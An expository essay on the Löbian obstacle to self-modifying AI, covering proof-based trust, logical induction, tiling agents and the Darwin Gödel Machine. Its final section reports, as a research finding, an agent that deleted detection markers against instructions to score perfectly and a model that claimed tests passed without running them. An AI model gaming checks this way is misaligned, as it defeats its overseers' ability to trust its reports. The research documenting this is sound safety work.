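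This argument should not apply to some small rewrites. If the delivery robot can prove that a new routine does the same thing more efficiently and changes nothing else the robot will ever do, the rewrite is an improvement whether or not the axioms are consistent. The difficulty arises when a rewrite changes the machine's later decisions, because its value then depends on how good those decisions will be.

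### Successors that use weaker systems

Löb's theorem does not stop one system from trusting a different one. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let T₁ be T₀ with the added assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss an agent that uses this sequence to approve its successors. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅.

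After seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and has no lower system to give a successor. Starting at a higher number only delays this. Logicians can extend the sequence past all the finite numbers, but even then every descending path through it ends after finitely many steps. Each successor also proves less than its parent. For example, T₇ proves that T₆ is consistent, but T₆ does not.

The restriction applies even if the agent leaves itself unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares treat doing nothing as a rewrite that produces an identical agent, so an agent using T₇ can't justify continuing to use T₇.

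### The procrastination paradox

Other ways of letting an agent trust its future self can also go wrong, so the obstacle may not be just a technicality of formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares give a simple example. An agent wants someone to press a button, but doesn't care when. At each step it can either press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves it in exactly the same situation at the next step.

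The agent reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, at the next step it will either press it or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Because it trusts its own proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed in both cases and that waiting does no harm. It reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button, although it was always certain that it would.

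An agent that uses plain ZFC avoids this problem because it can't prove that its future self will get the button pressed. It can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. This makes the obstacle look less like a defect to remove, since a repair that gives an agent too much trust in itself would bring the paradox back.

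The paradox depends on the goal having no deadline. If the agent has to press the button by Friday, it can't put the job off on Friday, and on Thursday it can work out what it will do on Friday without any general trust in its own proofs.

### Chains of trust that never run out

If trust runs out when each system is weaker than the last, one alternative is an endless upward chain in which T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and so on. The obvious version of this fails, even though no system in the chain has an axiom saying that it trusts itself. T₀ can prove that adding 1 to every subscript turns any proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁, so it can prove that T₁ proves whatever T₀ proves. Since T₀ trusts T₁, it also trusts itself, and is therefore inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

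Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe a way to block this reasoning. In their version, Tₙ includes the assumption that whatever the next system proves is true, provided that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. T₀ can check this condition for any particular number but can't prove that it holds for all of them, so it can no longer move whole proofs up the chain. But T₀ can prove that the condition fails for some number, so an agent using T₀ would believe that standard set theory is inconsistent, which mathematicians have no reason to think.

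Fallenstein later found an infinite chain of systems in which each trusts the next and all prove only true statements. The trust is limited to statements that every number has some property a computer can check. "The pressure is below the limit at every time step" qualifies if a computer can simulate the plant. "Someone presses the button at some time step" does not, because it is about *some* time step rather than every one. An agent can therefore trust its successors' proofs that a particular disaster will never happen, but this result doesn't let it trust their proofs that a job will eventually get done. The restriction blocks the reasoning that led to endless procrastination.

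Fallenstein and Soares apply the result to an agent with a fallback plan, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that suggests other acts. The agent doesn't have to trust this component, because it accepts a suggestion only with a proof that the suggested act has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. Otherwise it follows the fallback. To put this comparison in the required form, Fallenstein and Soares give later rewards smaller weights, so that the weights have a finite sum. With weights of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, everything after the first eleven steps can add at most 1/1,024. The agent can then compare the two options over any finite number of steps, assuming that in the remaining steps the suggested act earns the maximum reward and the fallback earns none. The suggested act is at least as good as the fallback exactly when it passes every such comparison, and a computer can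 carry out each one.

An agent of this kind can approve an endless series of successors. It also needs an exact mathematical definition of its environment, which no real agent has. Fallenstein and Soares say a fully satisfying solution is still an open problem.

### Changing the rule for acting

Weaver's repair would let the machine act on a proof that A is provable, as well as on a proof of A itself. This deals with the trustworthy assistant and the proof that is too long to write down, but not with every case. The machine might prove "either opening the valve is safe, or T proves that it is safe". A proof of either half would be enough for it to act, but it doesn't know which half holds, and the rule doesn't cover the combined statement. Or it might prove that for each day it *could* prove the plant will be safe on that day, without being able to prove that the plant will be safe every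 day.

The machine seems to lack a general concept of truth, like the one Yudkowsky wanted for his isolated AI. With one, it could reason that whichever half holds, it is true that opening the valve is safe. But Tarski's undefinability theorem rules out a truth predicate for all the sentences of the machine's own language. A truth predicate for the original language alone wouldn't cover the machine's future proofs, because those proofs will use the predicate.

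Weaver instead adds a predicate for *assertibility*, where a sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. His axioms let the machine infer "A is assertible" from A, but not A from "A is assertible". They also don't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the system doesn't prove that they are true. Weaver also shows that if the arithmetic he starts from is sound, the system never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that one is assertible.

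A machine that may act on "it is assertible that opening the valve is safe" can rely on its assistant. In effect, its designers have made the inference from assertible to true for it and built the result into its rule for acting. It is harder for the machine to approve a successor that also acts on assertibility, because the machine can show only that "the successor's acts are assertibly safe" is itself assertible. Each further generation adds another layer of assertibility.

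### Objections

Some critics think designers could simply require a proof that every change is safe. Engineers already prove useful things about complicated software. For example, they might sort the possible states of a valve controller into a few hundred groups and have a computer confirm that no sequence of moves between the groups leads to an overflow. Such a proof follows what the program does and requires no trust in other proofs. An AI that built only successors it could analyze this way would never face the Löbian obstacle.

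Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent already requires a proof of safety before it accepts a change. An agent can analyze its successor in detail if it can understand how the successor will behave. But over a long series of rewrites, a much more capable AI will design the millionth version, using methods the original AI doesn't understand. The original would need a general argument that every version is safe because every version accepts only changes proved safe. People find this convincing because they assume that a change proved safe is safe, but T, the theory the agent uses for its proofs, can't prove that about itself.

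Designers can avoid the problem by keeping part of the system fixed. If people have approved that part, the AI doesn't have to approve it again. In the discussion of the 2013 announcement, one commenter suggested an AI whose beliefs change but whose methods of thinking and deciding never do. Such an AI couldn't wreck itself with a bad rewrite, but the commenter conceded that it might not be able to become very intelligent. More recently, a commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about research on agents that approve similar successors, preferred to assume a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm while the AI itself becomes very powerful. The commenter thought the Löbian obstacle was important for fully self-improving AI but added a lot of difficulty.

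Another objection is that an agent's confidence in its logic doesn't have to be a theorem of that logic. Any agent that acts on proofs in T already takes T to be sound, or it would have no reason to act on them. It can hold that belief outside T and then accept a proof in T from anyone, including its successor.

This solves the problem of the assistant, but it solves the problem of the successor only once. Suppose the plant's AI approves a successor because it believes, from outside T, that T is sound. If the successor acts only on proofs in T, it can't approve a successor of its own. If it also uses the outside belief to decide what to approve, the original AI has to trust T *together with* that belief, but it believed only that T was sound. The original AI is in the same position as an agent using T₁ that can approve a successor using T₀. Leaving the belief out of the formal system doesn't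 help, because the belief must still affect which acts the agent approves if it is to help the agent approve a successor.

### Changing the logic of belief

A more radical response is to change the rules for belief. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that Löb's theorem applies to more than proof. Its derivation also works for belief if an agent meets four conditions:

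- it can form sentences about its own beliefs that refer to themselves;
- it believes whatever follows from its beliefs by a single inference;
- it believes every theorem of its logic;
- whenever it believes something, it believes that it believes it.

The last condition, *positive introspection*, is part of KD45, the standard logic of belief. KD45 also includes the two conditions about inference and theorems, and adds that the agent never believes a contradiction. The agent believes all the theorems, so it believes that it doesn't believe contradictions. By Löb's theorem, it then believes a contradiction. The usual logics of knowledge also become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences.

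Ahrenbach gives up positive introspection. In one of his two logics, an agent that believes something cannot also believe that it doesn't *know* it. In the other, weaker logic, the agent cannot know that it doesn't know it. He calls both logics *Löb-safe* because Löb's theorem doesn't follow in them. His proposal is plausible for people, who are often unsure what they believe, but it suits the plant's AI less well. When a formal system that can check proofs proves something, it can also prove that it has done so. For proof, the equivalent of positive introspection is therefore a theorem, not an optional axiom, and the AI could drop it only by losing some of its ability to reason about programs.

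The *Knower paradox* is a further difficulty that doesn't involve positive introspection. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz derives it in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox* from a sentence G that amounts to "I do not know this sentence". Knowledge has to be true, so if I knew G, then G would be true and I wouldn't know it. Therefore I don't know G. But that conclusion is G itself, so I have just proved G, and anyone who follows a proof from premises they know ought to know its conclusion. So I know G, which contradicts the conclusion that I don't.

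The derivation requires only that knowledge is true and that the agent knows what it can prove. Ahrenbach keeps both assumptions and wants his logics to allow self-referential sentences. His logics avoid Löb's theorem, but they still seem to lead to a contradiction if they allow G.

Paradoxes of this kind are older than research on self-modifying AI. Schwarz cites papers by Richard Montague from 1963 and Richmond Thomason from 1980, and adds a version about belief. Suppose a computer program could list all of someone's mathematical beliefs, and these are consistent with arithmetic. Then the statement that they are consistent, written as a sentence of arithmetic, doesn't follow from them. Schwarz first concluded that such a person can't consistently believe that their mathematical beliefs are consistent. A commenter replied that someone could believe this in ordinary words without believing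 the enormous arithmetical sentence that expresses it, and Schwarz agreed that his argument had a gap. This reply is harder to apply to an AI that reads its own code, because the AI could work out the arithmetical sentence.

Schwarz suspects that the ordinary concepts of knowledge and belief, like the ordinary concept of truth, are slightly inconsistent. People get by with them because they seldom construct sentences like G and don't draw every conclusion the concepts allow. But a proof searcher built with the same concepts may eventually find the contradiction.

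### Which agents need the theory

For an agent that acts only on proofs and must approve successors that do the same, the argument supports two of the three kinds of need. The agent needs an acceptable way to get from "T proves that this is safe" to acting as if it is safe. Its builders need a theory of how to provide one, because the obvious choices either stop the agent from building successors or let it approve anything. Testing might not reveal a bad choice, because an agent with an inconsistent trust axiom could run well for years before its proof search found the inconsistency.

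This is also the clearest answer to Yudkowsky's challenge to BobTheBob. The agent needs to distinguish what is provable from what is true, but it doesn't need to settle what kind of thing is true, because the argument is the same in each case. For this kind of agent, that is roughly the line BobTheBob asked about between what is needed and what isn't, and what is needed is mostly mathematical logic.

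The argument doesn't show that other AI systems need any of this. A language model doesn't need a proof before it answers, and its developers choose its replacement by testing. A self-modifying system can also rely on tests, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does instead of proving that its rewrites are improvements. Yudkowsky himself described the 2013 draft's content as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they expect a self-improving AI to use something like it whenever it needs to be very confident about a successor's source code.

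The obstacle may not arise if the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a program that estimates mathematical quantities from incomplete arguments and revises its estimates as it receives new ones. Löb's theorem does not seem to stop such a program from trusting itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and it sketches conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility would preserve their own design. Logical induction, which assigns credences to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, is the best-developed way for an agent to reason probabilistically about its own reasoning. But Paul Christiano and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, had earlier tried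 to use probabilities to avoid the obstacle, and Fallenstein found that the procrastination paradox came back in almost the same form.

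## Replacing proof with graded belief about one's own reasoning

An agent that acts only on proofs must either fully accept a claim about its own reasoning or do without it, while an agent that has degrees of belief can be very slightly wrong about itself. In 2013 Christiano and his colleagues showed that even an arbitrarily small error of this kind avoids a contradiction that Tarski used to prove a limit on what a language can express about itself.

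### The liar sentence

Tarski's *undefinability theorem* covers any theory with standard logic and enough arithmetic to form sentences that refer to themselves. If such a theory is consistent, it has no predicate True for which it proves

True('φ') ↔ φ

for every sentence φ of its own language. This is the T-schema, with 'φ' as the name of φ.

Suppose a theory did have such a predicate. The technique behind the proof of Löb's theorem would then give a sentence G for which the theory proves

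G ↔ ¬True('G')

so G amounts to "this sentence is not true". But the T-schema gives True('G') ↔ G. Together they imply that G is true if and only if it isn't, so the theory is inconsistent.

This is a problem for Yudkowsky's isolated AI, because its rule that true beliefs tend to predict well is itself one of its beliefs. The most popular remedy is to define truth for one language inside a richer one, but then the AI can never apply the word "true" to everything in the language it is using. Another remedy is to count the liar sentence as undefined, meaning neither true nor false. A 2013 post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, quotes two complaints about this from Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They object that such a language has no predicate for testing whether a sentence is undefined, and that nothing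 limits how many sentences are undefined.

### Credences about one's own credences

The four authors kept ordinary logic and replaced True with a symbol P for the system's own credence. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) they proved that credences can obey the laws of probability and also satisfy a *reflection principle*. For every sentence φ, including sentences that contain P, and for all rational numbers a and b,

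*if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.*

For example, a system whose credence in rain is 0.7 is certain that this credence is between 0.69 and 0.71, and about any narrower range around 0.7, but the principle doesn't make it certain that the credence is exactly 0.7. The inequalities have to be strict. A commenter on *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* quotes the post as using "≤" for the first pair. If a and b are both 1, that version requires the system to be certain that its credence in a tautology is both above 1 and below 1.

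Let G be the sentence "my credence in this sentence is below one half", or P('G') < ½. Suppose the system's credence in G is 0.3. By the principle, it is certain that this credence is between 0.2 and 0.5. It is therefore certain of G, so its credence in G must be 1, which contradicts the assumption. If its credence is instead 0.8, it is certain that this credence is between 0.5 and 0.9, and therefore that G is false. Its credence in G must then be 0, which is again a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out every value except ½.

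Giving G a credence of ½ produces no contradiction. The system is certain that its credence lies within any given margin of ½, but every margin includes numbers on both sides, so it can remain undecided about whether the credence is below ½. An outsider can see that G is false, since ½ is not below ½. The system therefore stays consistent by giving a false sentence about itself a credence of ½. Its designers considered this a minor drawback, because an AI has to treat most meaningful statements as uncertain anyway.

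Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to credences, so a system can trust itself about a sentence without being forced to accept it. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* discusses sentences like H, "my credence in this sentence is above one half". If the system's credence in H is above ½, the principle pushes it to 1, and if it is below ½, the principle pushes it to 0. Either result is stable. But T has to prove the corresponding sentence about proof, "T proves this sentence", because T can trivially prove that if it proves the sentence then the sentence is true, and by Löb's theorem it then proves the sentence.

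Philosophers have also tried giving up definite probabilities for some sentences. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* extends to probability Saul Kripke's theory of truth, which leaves the liar sentence undefined. For some sentences, the resulting theory establishes only that the probability is in the range from 0 to 1. The paper also argues that principles about probability should use a truth predicate to get from the name of a sentence to the sentence itself, so on this approach credences supplement a concept of truth rather than replace it.

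For each possible assignment of credences, the 2013 proof considers the assignments that would describe it correctly, then uses a fixed-point theorem to show that at least one assignment describes itself correctly. No algorithm can compute such an assignment, because it gives every theorem a credence of 1 and every refutable sentence a credence of 0, and no program can separate the two in all cases.

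### Beliefs as market prices

A real agent needs credences it can compute without first working out everything that follows from what it knows. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this, since it requires a reasoner to be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as of 1 + 1 = 2.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) weakens the requirement. It treats credences as prices in a market that opens once a day. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 75 cents represents a credence of 75%. A separate program, the *deductive process*, slowly publishes theorems. *Traders* are programs that use the day's number and the prices so far to decide what to buy and sell. A trader is *efficient* if the time it takes to produce its strategy for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

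On a given day, a trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit over time. A market is a *logical inductor* if it meets the *logical induction criterion*, which is that no efficient trader exploits it.

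Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day risks only what it spends before the deductive process publishes the theorem, and gains 50 cents a day afterwards, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If it buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents and ten of another at 30 cents, it spends $5. Once the process proves that at least one of them is true, the shares are worth at least $10.

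The criterion resembles the money pump, except that it protects the agent only against opponents with limited computing power. An opponent who knows a logical fact that the agent doesn't know can win money from the agent, so the agent would have to know all of mathematics to be protected against every opponent.

This requirement makes prices settle down, because if they kept swinging, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Prices also come to reflect patterns long before anybody can prove the individual cases. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. A logical inductor learns to give a high price on day n to the claim that the nth output will be 0, 1 or 2, even if running the program on that input would take far longer than n days. If the digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to price each claim that a distant digit is a 7 at about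 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to build a logical inductor:

1. A budgeting program scales down each trader's orders so that it can never lose more than a fixed amount.
2. A "trading firm" combines the budgeted traders. It adds another trader from an endless list each day and gives later ones less weight, so that the firm as a whole can never lose more than $2.
3. A market maker examines the firm's strategy for day n and searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

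The firm's total gains stay below ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, or $1. No efficient trader can exploit the market, because the firm would then receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited profits and gain more than $1.

A share in the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" pays $1 if its price is below 50 cents, so traders should buy it, and nothing at 50 cents or above, so they should sell. No price would work if traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, so Garrabrant and colleagues require a trader's orders to change continuously with the price. For example, a trader might order 10 × (0.5 − price) shares, which means buying half a share at 45 cents, selling half a share at 55 cents and doing nothing at 50. Continuity guarantees that suitable prices exist, by another fixed-point theorem, and the market maker can find close enough ones by trying every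 possibility.

As the inductor learns how these sentences work, their prices approach 50 cents. Each price is an exact number, so anyone can check afterwards which side of 50 cents it fell on, but no efficient trader can make unlimited profits by guessing the side in advance. This is much like the 2013 result for G, except that here an algorithm computes the prices.

### Trusting later credences

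An agent that builds or becomes a successor needs to rely on beliefs it doesn't have yet. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem that is roughly

*P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p*

where the error shrinks to zero as time passes. Suppose the chemical plant's AI uses a logical inductor to study a new valve program, and currently doubts that the program is free of a certain fault. If it supposes that after a month's computation it will be more than 95% confident that the program is free of the fault, its credence on that supposition should already be about 95% or more. It doesn't need to know what it will discover during the month.

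The theorem must make an exception for paradoxes. Let φ be "next month my credence in this sentence will be below one half". If that credence will be one half or more, φ is false, so the right credence in φ under that condition is 0, not one half or more. The exact theorem avoids this mistake by replacing the sharp condition "above p" with one that takes effect gradually over a tiny range of credences. The inductor can then trust its later credences in general and still recognize that a particular one would be wrong.

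A logical inductor also gains limited confidence that its axioms are consistent. The plant's AI could not prove that T is consistent. An inductor that receives T's theorems learns to be nearly certain, by day n, that T has no proof of a contradiction shorter than f(n) symbols, where f can be any function a computer can calculate, however fast it grows. The same holds for any other consistent theory, including one stronger than T. The inductor also learns to reject inconsistent theories long before it could find the contradictions, provided that an efficient program can list those theories. It therefore does more than a program that assumes every theory is consistent until refuted.

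A logical inductor never becomes certain that T is consistent, meaning that no proof in T, however long, reaches a contradiction. The 2013 logic and logical induction therefore both leave Gödel's and Löb's theorems intact. They give an agent something weaker than the proof it lacked, which may be enough for it to act.

### What logical induction does not provide

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, summarize the result as "strong trust in their own reasoning process". The result covers a great many sentences, but it is weak for an agent that has to make a decision on a particular day, because the market would still satisfy the criterion if someone replaced its prices for the first million days with random numbers.

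No general method can calculate how long to wait, either. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any threshold below $1, such as 99 or 99.9 cents, and name a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that threshold if the sentence were provable. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1, so for some threshold it would be too low after the named day. Anyone could then find out whether a sentence was provable by watching its price while also searching for a proof. No program can determine this for every sentence, so the supposed program cannot exist.

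The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, because the market maker tries lists of prices one by one while the trading firm keeps growing. Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend it to be practical. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's uncomputable theory of ideal prediction, which rewards accurate predictors and penalizes complicated ones, much as some methods that engineers use do. They hope logical induction will prove similarly useful, but the analogy is only weak evidence that it will.

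Finally, a logical inductor has credences but doesn't act on them, and it can't direct its effort toward a question someone needs answered. An agent that uses one to compare actions also has to consider what would follow if its program produced an output that it won't produce. Once the deductive process has ruled out that output, the theorems no longer guarantee that the inductor's answers will be sensible.

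### From trusting beliefs to trusting successors

An agent with good credences may still want to modify its later self. Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if the first would not prefer to modify the second when given the chance. They illustrate the difficulty with *counterfactual mugging*, a problem in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads.

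Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that maximizes expected utility on its current information refuses. Its earlier self would therefore want to rewrite it to pay. The two selves don't disagree about the coin, the predictor or the stakes, so better credences would not help.

An agent that follows Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* chooses the act it would have wanted to commit to before learning anything, so it pays the $10. Demski and colleagues prove that if such an agent selects its complete plan for all situations at once, and only its outward behavior affects its payoffs, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. Any plan that includes self-modification has a counterpart that produces the same behavior without it. They find this unsatisfying because the agent has already worked out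 everything it will do, which conflicts with the Vingean principle.

A more realistic agent makes each decision as it arises, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a green button and a red button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red, and it would earn more if it were rewritten to always press green.

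Demski and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind also has no reason to modify itself if it faces no such coordination problems and meets several other conditions. One is that each modification can change only one later response. Another is that the agent knows the rule its later self will follow, though not what that self will choose. The most demanding condition is that the agent values a choice made by that rule at least as highly as the best choice it could name now. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it comes close to violating the Vingean principle.

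*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a set of undated research notes, relaxes this condition. It shows that if the agent underestimates its later choice by at most ε, no self-modification can look better to it by more than ε. The agent still has to learn to shrink ε to zero for all the modifications open to it, and the relaxed condition does not guarantee that it will.

Demski and colleagues would like to derive such conditions from logical induction, but they face two problems. First, an updateless agent defers to its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. Second, the agent has to consider each state of belief it might be in, but a sentence describing all of an inductor's current prices would be too long for the inductor to have priced yet. They suggest extra conditions that might solve both problems, but do not prove that these would be enough.

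In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), Demski describes an idea from Garrabrant for improving the theorems by letting different instances of the agent communicate. Other researchers still work with proofs. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) considers a program that can't prove itself safe until a small change restores its trust in itself. *Abram Demski*, a page from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, describes a project that uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent an AI's, in order to study when one should trust the other. The project aims to produce advice for engineers who build language models, but has not yet done so.

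### How much of the obstacle remains

The Löbian obstacle still applies in full to an agent that requires proof. But Löb's theorem does not rule out general trust in one's own later beliefs for an agent that can act on credences, and logical induction shows that a program can have such trust.

But the theorem about later credences concerns the same inductor on a later day. The plant's AI has to approve a different, better program, including its future actions as well as its future beliefs. An inductor can learn to rely on another source by checking its claims, much as the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results. This helps somewhat with trusting a successor's beliefs, but a new successor has no track record. Trust in later beliefs alone also doesn't prevent an agent from putting off a task forever, the problem Fallenstein found in the 2013 logic.

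Giving up proof also brings back the accumulating risk that led Yudkowsky to want proof. Suppose an agent's nth rewrite of itself has a 1/(n + 1) chance of ruining its goals, independent of the other rewrites. The risk per rewrite shrinks toward zero, yet the chance that the agent's goals survive 1,000 rewrites is only 1 in 1,001. If the risk is 1/(n + 1)² instead, the chance of survival stays above one half however many rewrites there are. The risk per rewrite approaches zero in both cases, so a designer would also need to know how fast it shrinks.

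## Self-modification by testing instead of proof

Engineers might be able to keep the risk of each rewrite low without a theory of how an agent can trust itself. In 2013 Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student working on AI, argued with Yudkowsky about whether a self-modifying AI needs proofs.

### A billion changes

Steinhardt doubted that an AI could prove its changes safe or needed to. He pointed out that nearly all learning is self-modification, so existing AI programs already modify themselves constantly. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted an AI to be able to make a billion successive changes, none with a significant independent chance of disaster.

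Even a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster per change would leave an AI only a 37% chance of surviving a billion changes. For a 99% chance, the risk per change has to be about one in 100 billion. Trial and error can't establish a risk that small. To be 95% confident of it, an engineer would have to watch about 300 billion similar changes without a disaster, 300 times as many as the AI will make.

Another participant replied that the risks don't have to be equal. Risks of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on add up to less than 2%, no matter how many there are. Someone asked why the risks would fall so quickly, and the only answer was an analogy with the Chinese economy, which stagnated for a long time before it began to grow reliably.

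Steinhardt suggested using a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Fallenstein worked out how this might apply. Let X measure the AI's condition on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is a disaster from which it can't recover. Suppose the AI makes a change only if the expected value of X afterwards is at least its current value. Then the expected value of X at any later time is also at least its current value. Since X is never above 1, its expected value can't exceed the probability that it is above 0. So if X starts at 0.99, there is at least a 99% chance that it never reaches 0.

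This rule doesn't require the risks to be tiny or independent. If X is 0.9, the AI may accept a 1% risk of disaster as long as X will rise to at least 0.909 if the disaster doesn't happen. But the risks still have to shrink eventually. The AI can accept a 1% risk only ten times, because an eleventh would need to push X above 1.

Fallenstein thought the proposal mostly restated the problem, since nobody knew how to measure X or how to keep it from falling. Steinhardt found the restatement useful because it suggests that the AI should take a risk only when it expects to learn enough from it to reduce its later risks. Yudkowsky asked where the underlying statistical guarantees would come from. Test results support a guarantee if the later cases resemble the tests, and he said every change of context would break the guarantee. For example, a valve program that passes 10,000 tests with water may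 fail the first time the plant pumps oil.

Fallenstein also imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain trying to make itself superintelligent through billions of small changes while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected the emulation either to end up with different values or to stop early, because ordinary careful reasoning could not give it enough confidence in each change. Steinhardt did not think this captured their disagreement. His main complaint was that the case for studying Löb's theorem was abstract, while the concrete examples he knew from verifying programs counted against it. Fallenstein conceded that nobody could describe a real self-rewriting AI that would run into the Löbian obstacle, but said this was only because nobody could describe any real self-rewriting AI.

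### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Researchers have since built modest examples of self-modifying AI. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replace the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that a change to a real AI system will help.

Their system is a *coding agent*, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. It can't change the language model, but it can rewrite the tools and instructions around it. A separate program keeps an archive of agents, which starts with a single simple one, and repeats these steps:

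1. It picks a parent from the archive at random, favoring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. A second language model reads a record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it has lost the ability to edit code, the program discards it.
5. Otherwise the new agent joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. Promising agents attempt more tasks, up to 200, to give a more accurate score.

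In the first step, an agent with score a and n working children has a weight of

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance of selection is proportional to this weight. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine children has a weight of 0.05. One that solves 20% and has no children has a weight of 0.047, so the two are almost equally likely to become parents. The search can therefore return to agents that look unpromising, and the ancestors of the best agent on one benchmark include two that scored worse than their own parents.

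Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds each on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages. They also tried three restricted versions of the system.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
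| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive clearly matters, since the version without one made little progress. It is less clear how much the agents gained from becoming better at rewriting themselves. When the starting agent made all the changes, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. A full SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7%.

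Picking the highest of many noisy scores also tends to exaggerate progress. The best Polyglot agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks used during the search but only 30.7% of the whole benchmark, while the starting agent solved about 14% of each. Still, some of the improvement carried over to another benchmark and a newer model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice as much as the starting agent. When Zhang and colleagues gave it a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the starting agent with the same model. With the newer model, the best Polyglot agent scored only about one point higher on Polyglot than the starting agent.

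On SWE-bench, only 51.3% of the agents the system generated could still edit code. Nearly half of its rewrites therefore failed, while Yudkowsky's aim requires a failure rate of no more than one in 100 billion. The failures did little harm, because the tests detected them and the archive still contained working agents. Steinhardt was right that a system can rewrite itself usefully without proofs, at least where failures are easy to notice and undo. But Yudkowsky was worried about changes that damage an AI's goals, and an agent with damaged goals might still do well on programming tasks.

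### A perfect score from a disabled detector

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make the system fix a fault in its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call instead of making a real one. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed, although it had not run any.

To detect imaginary tool use, the researchers had the agent's code insert markers into its log whenever it really used a tool. A model imitating the log would tend to copy the markers into its own text, where a checking program could find them. An agent could earn up to one point for avoiding imaginary tool use, and up to two if it also used real tools throughout.

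One agent scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the record of real tool use and tried ways of removing the imaginary results. Another agent scored the maximum of 2 after only two rewrites. It had deleted the code that inserted the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the checking program had nothing to find even though the model could still invent results.

The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents during self-modification, and found that the agents cheated more often when it was visible. Hiding it was not enough, because the check depended on code the agents could change. The isolated AI that covers its own camera similarly gets a good score without accurate beliefs. An agent can cheat without intending to, since the search favors whatever scores well. Zhang and colleagues could recognize the perfect score as a failure because they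 knew what the markers were for and could inspect the changed code.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that agents better at programming tasks will also be better at improving themselves. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, report a mismatch between these two abilities. They judge an agent partly by its *clade*, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

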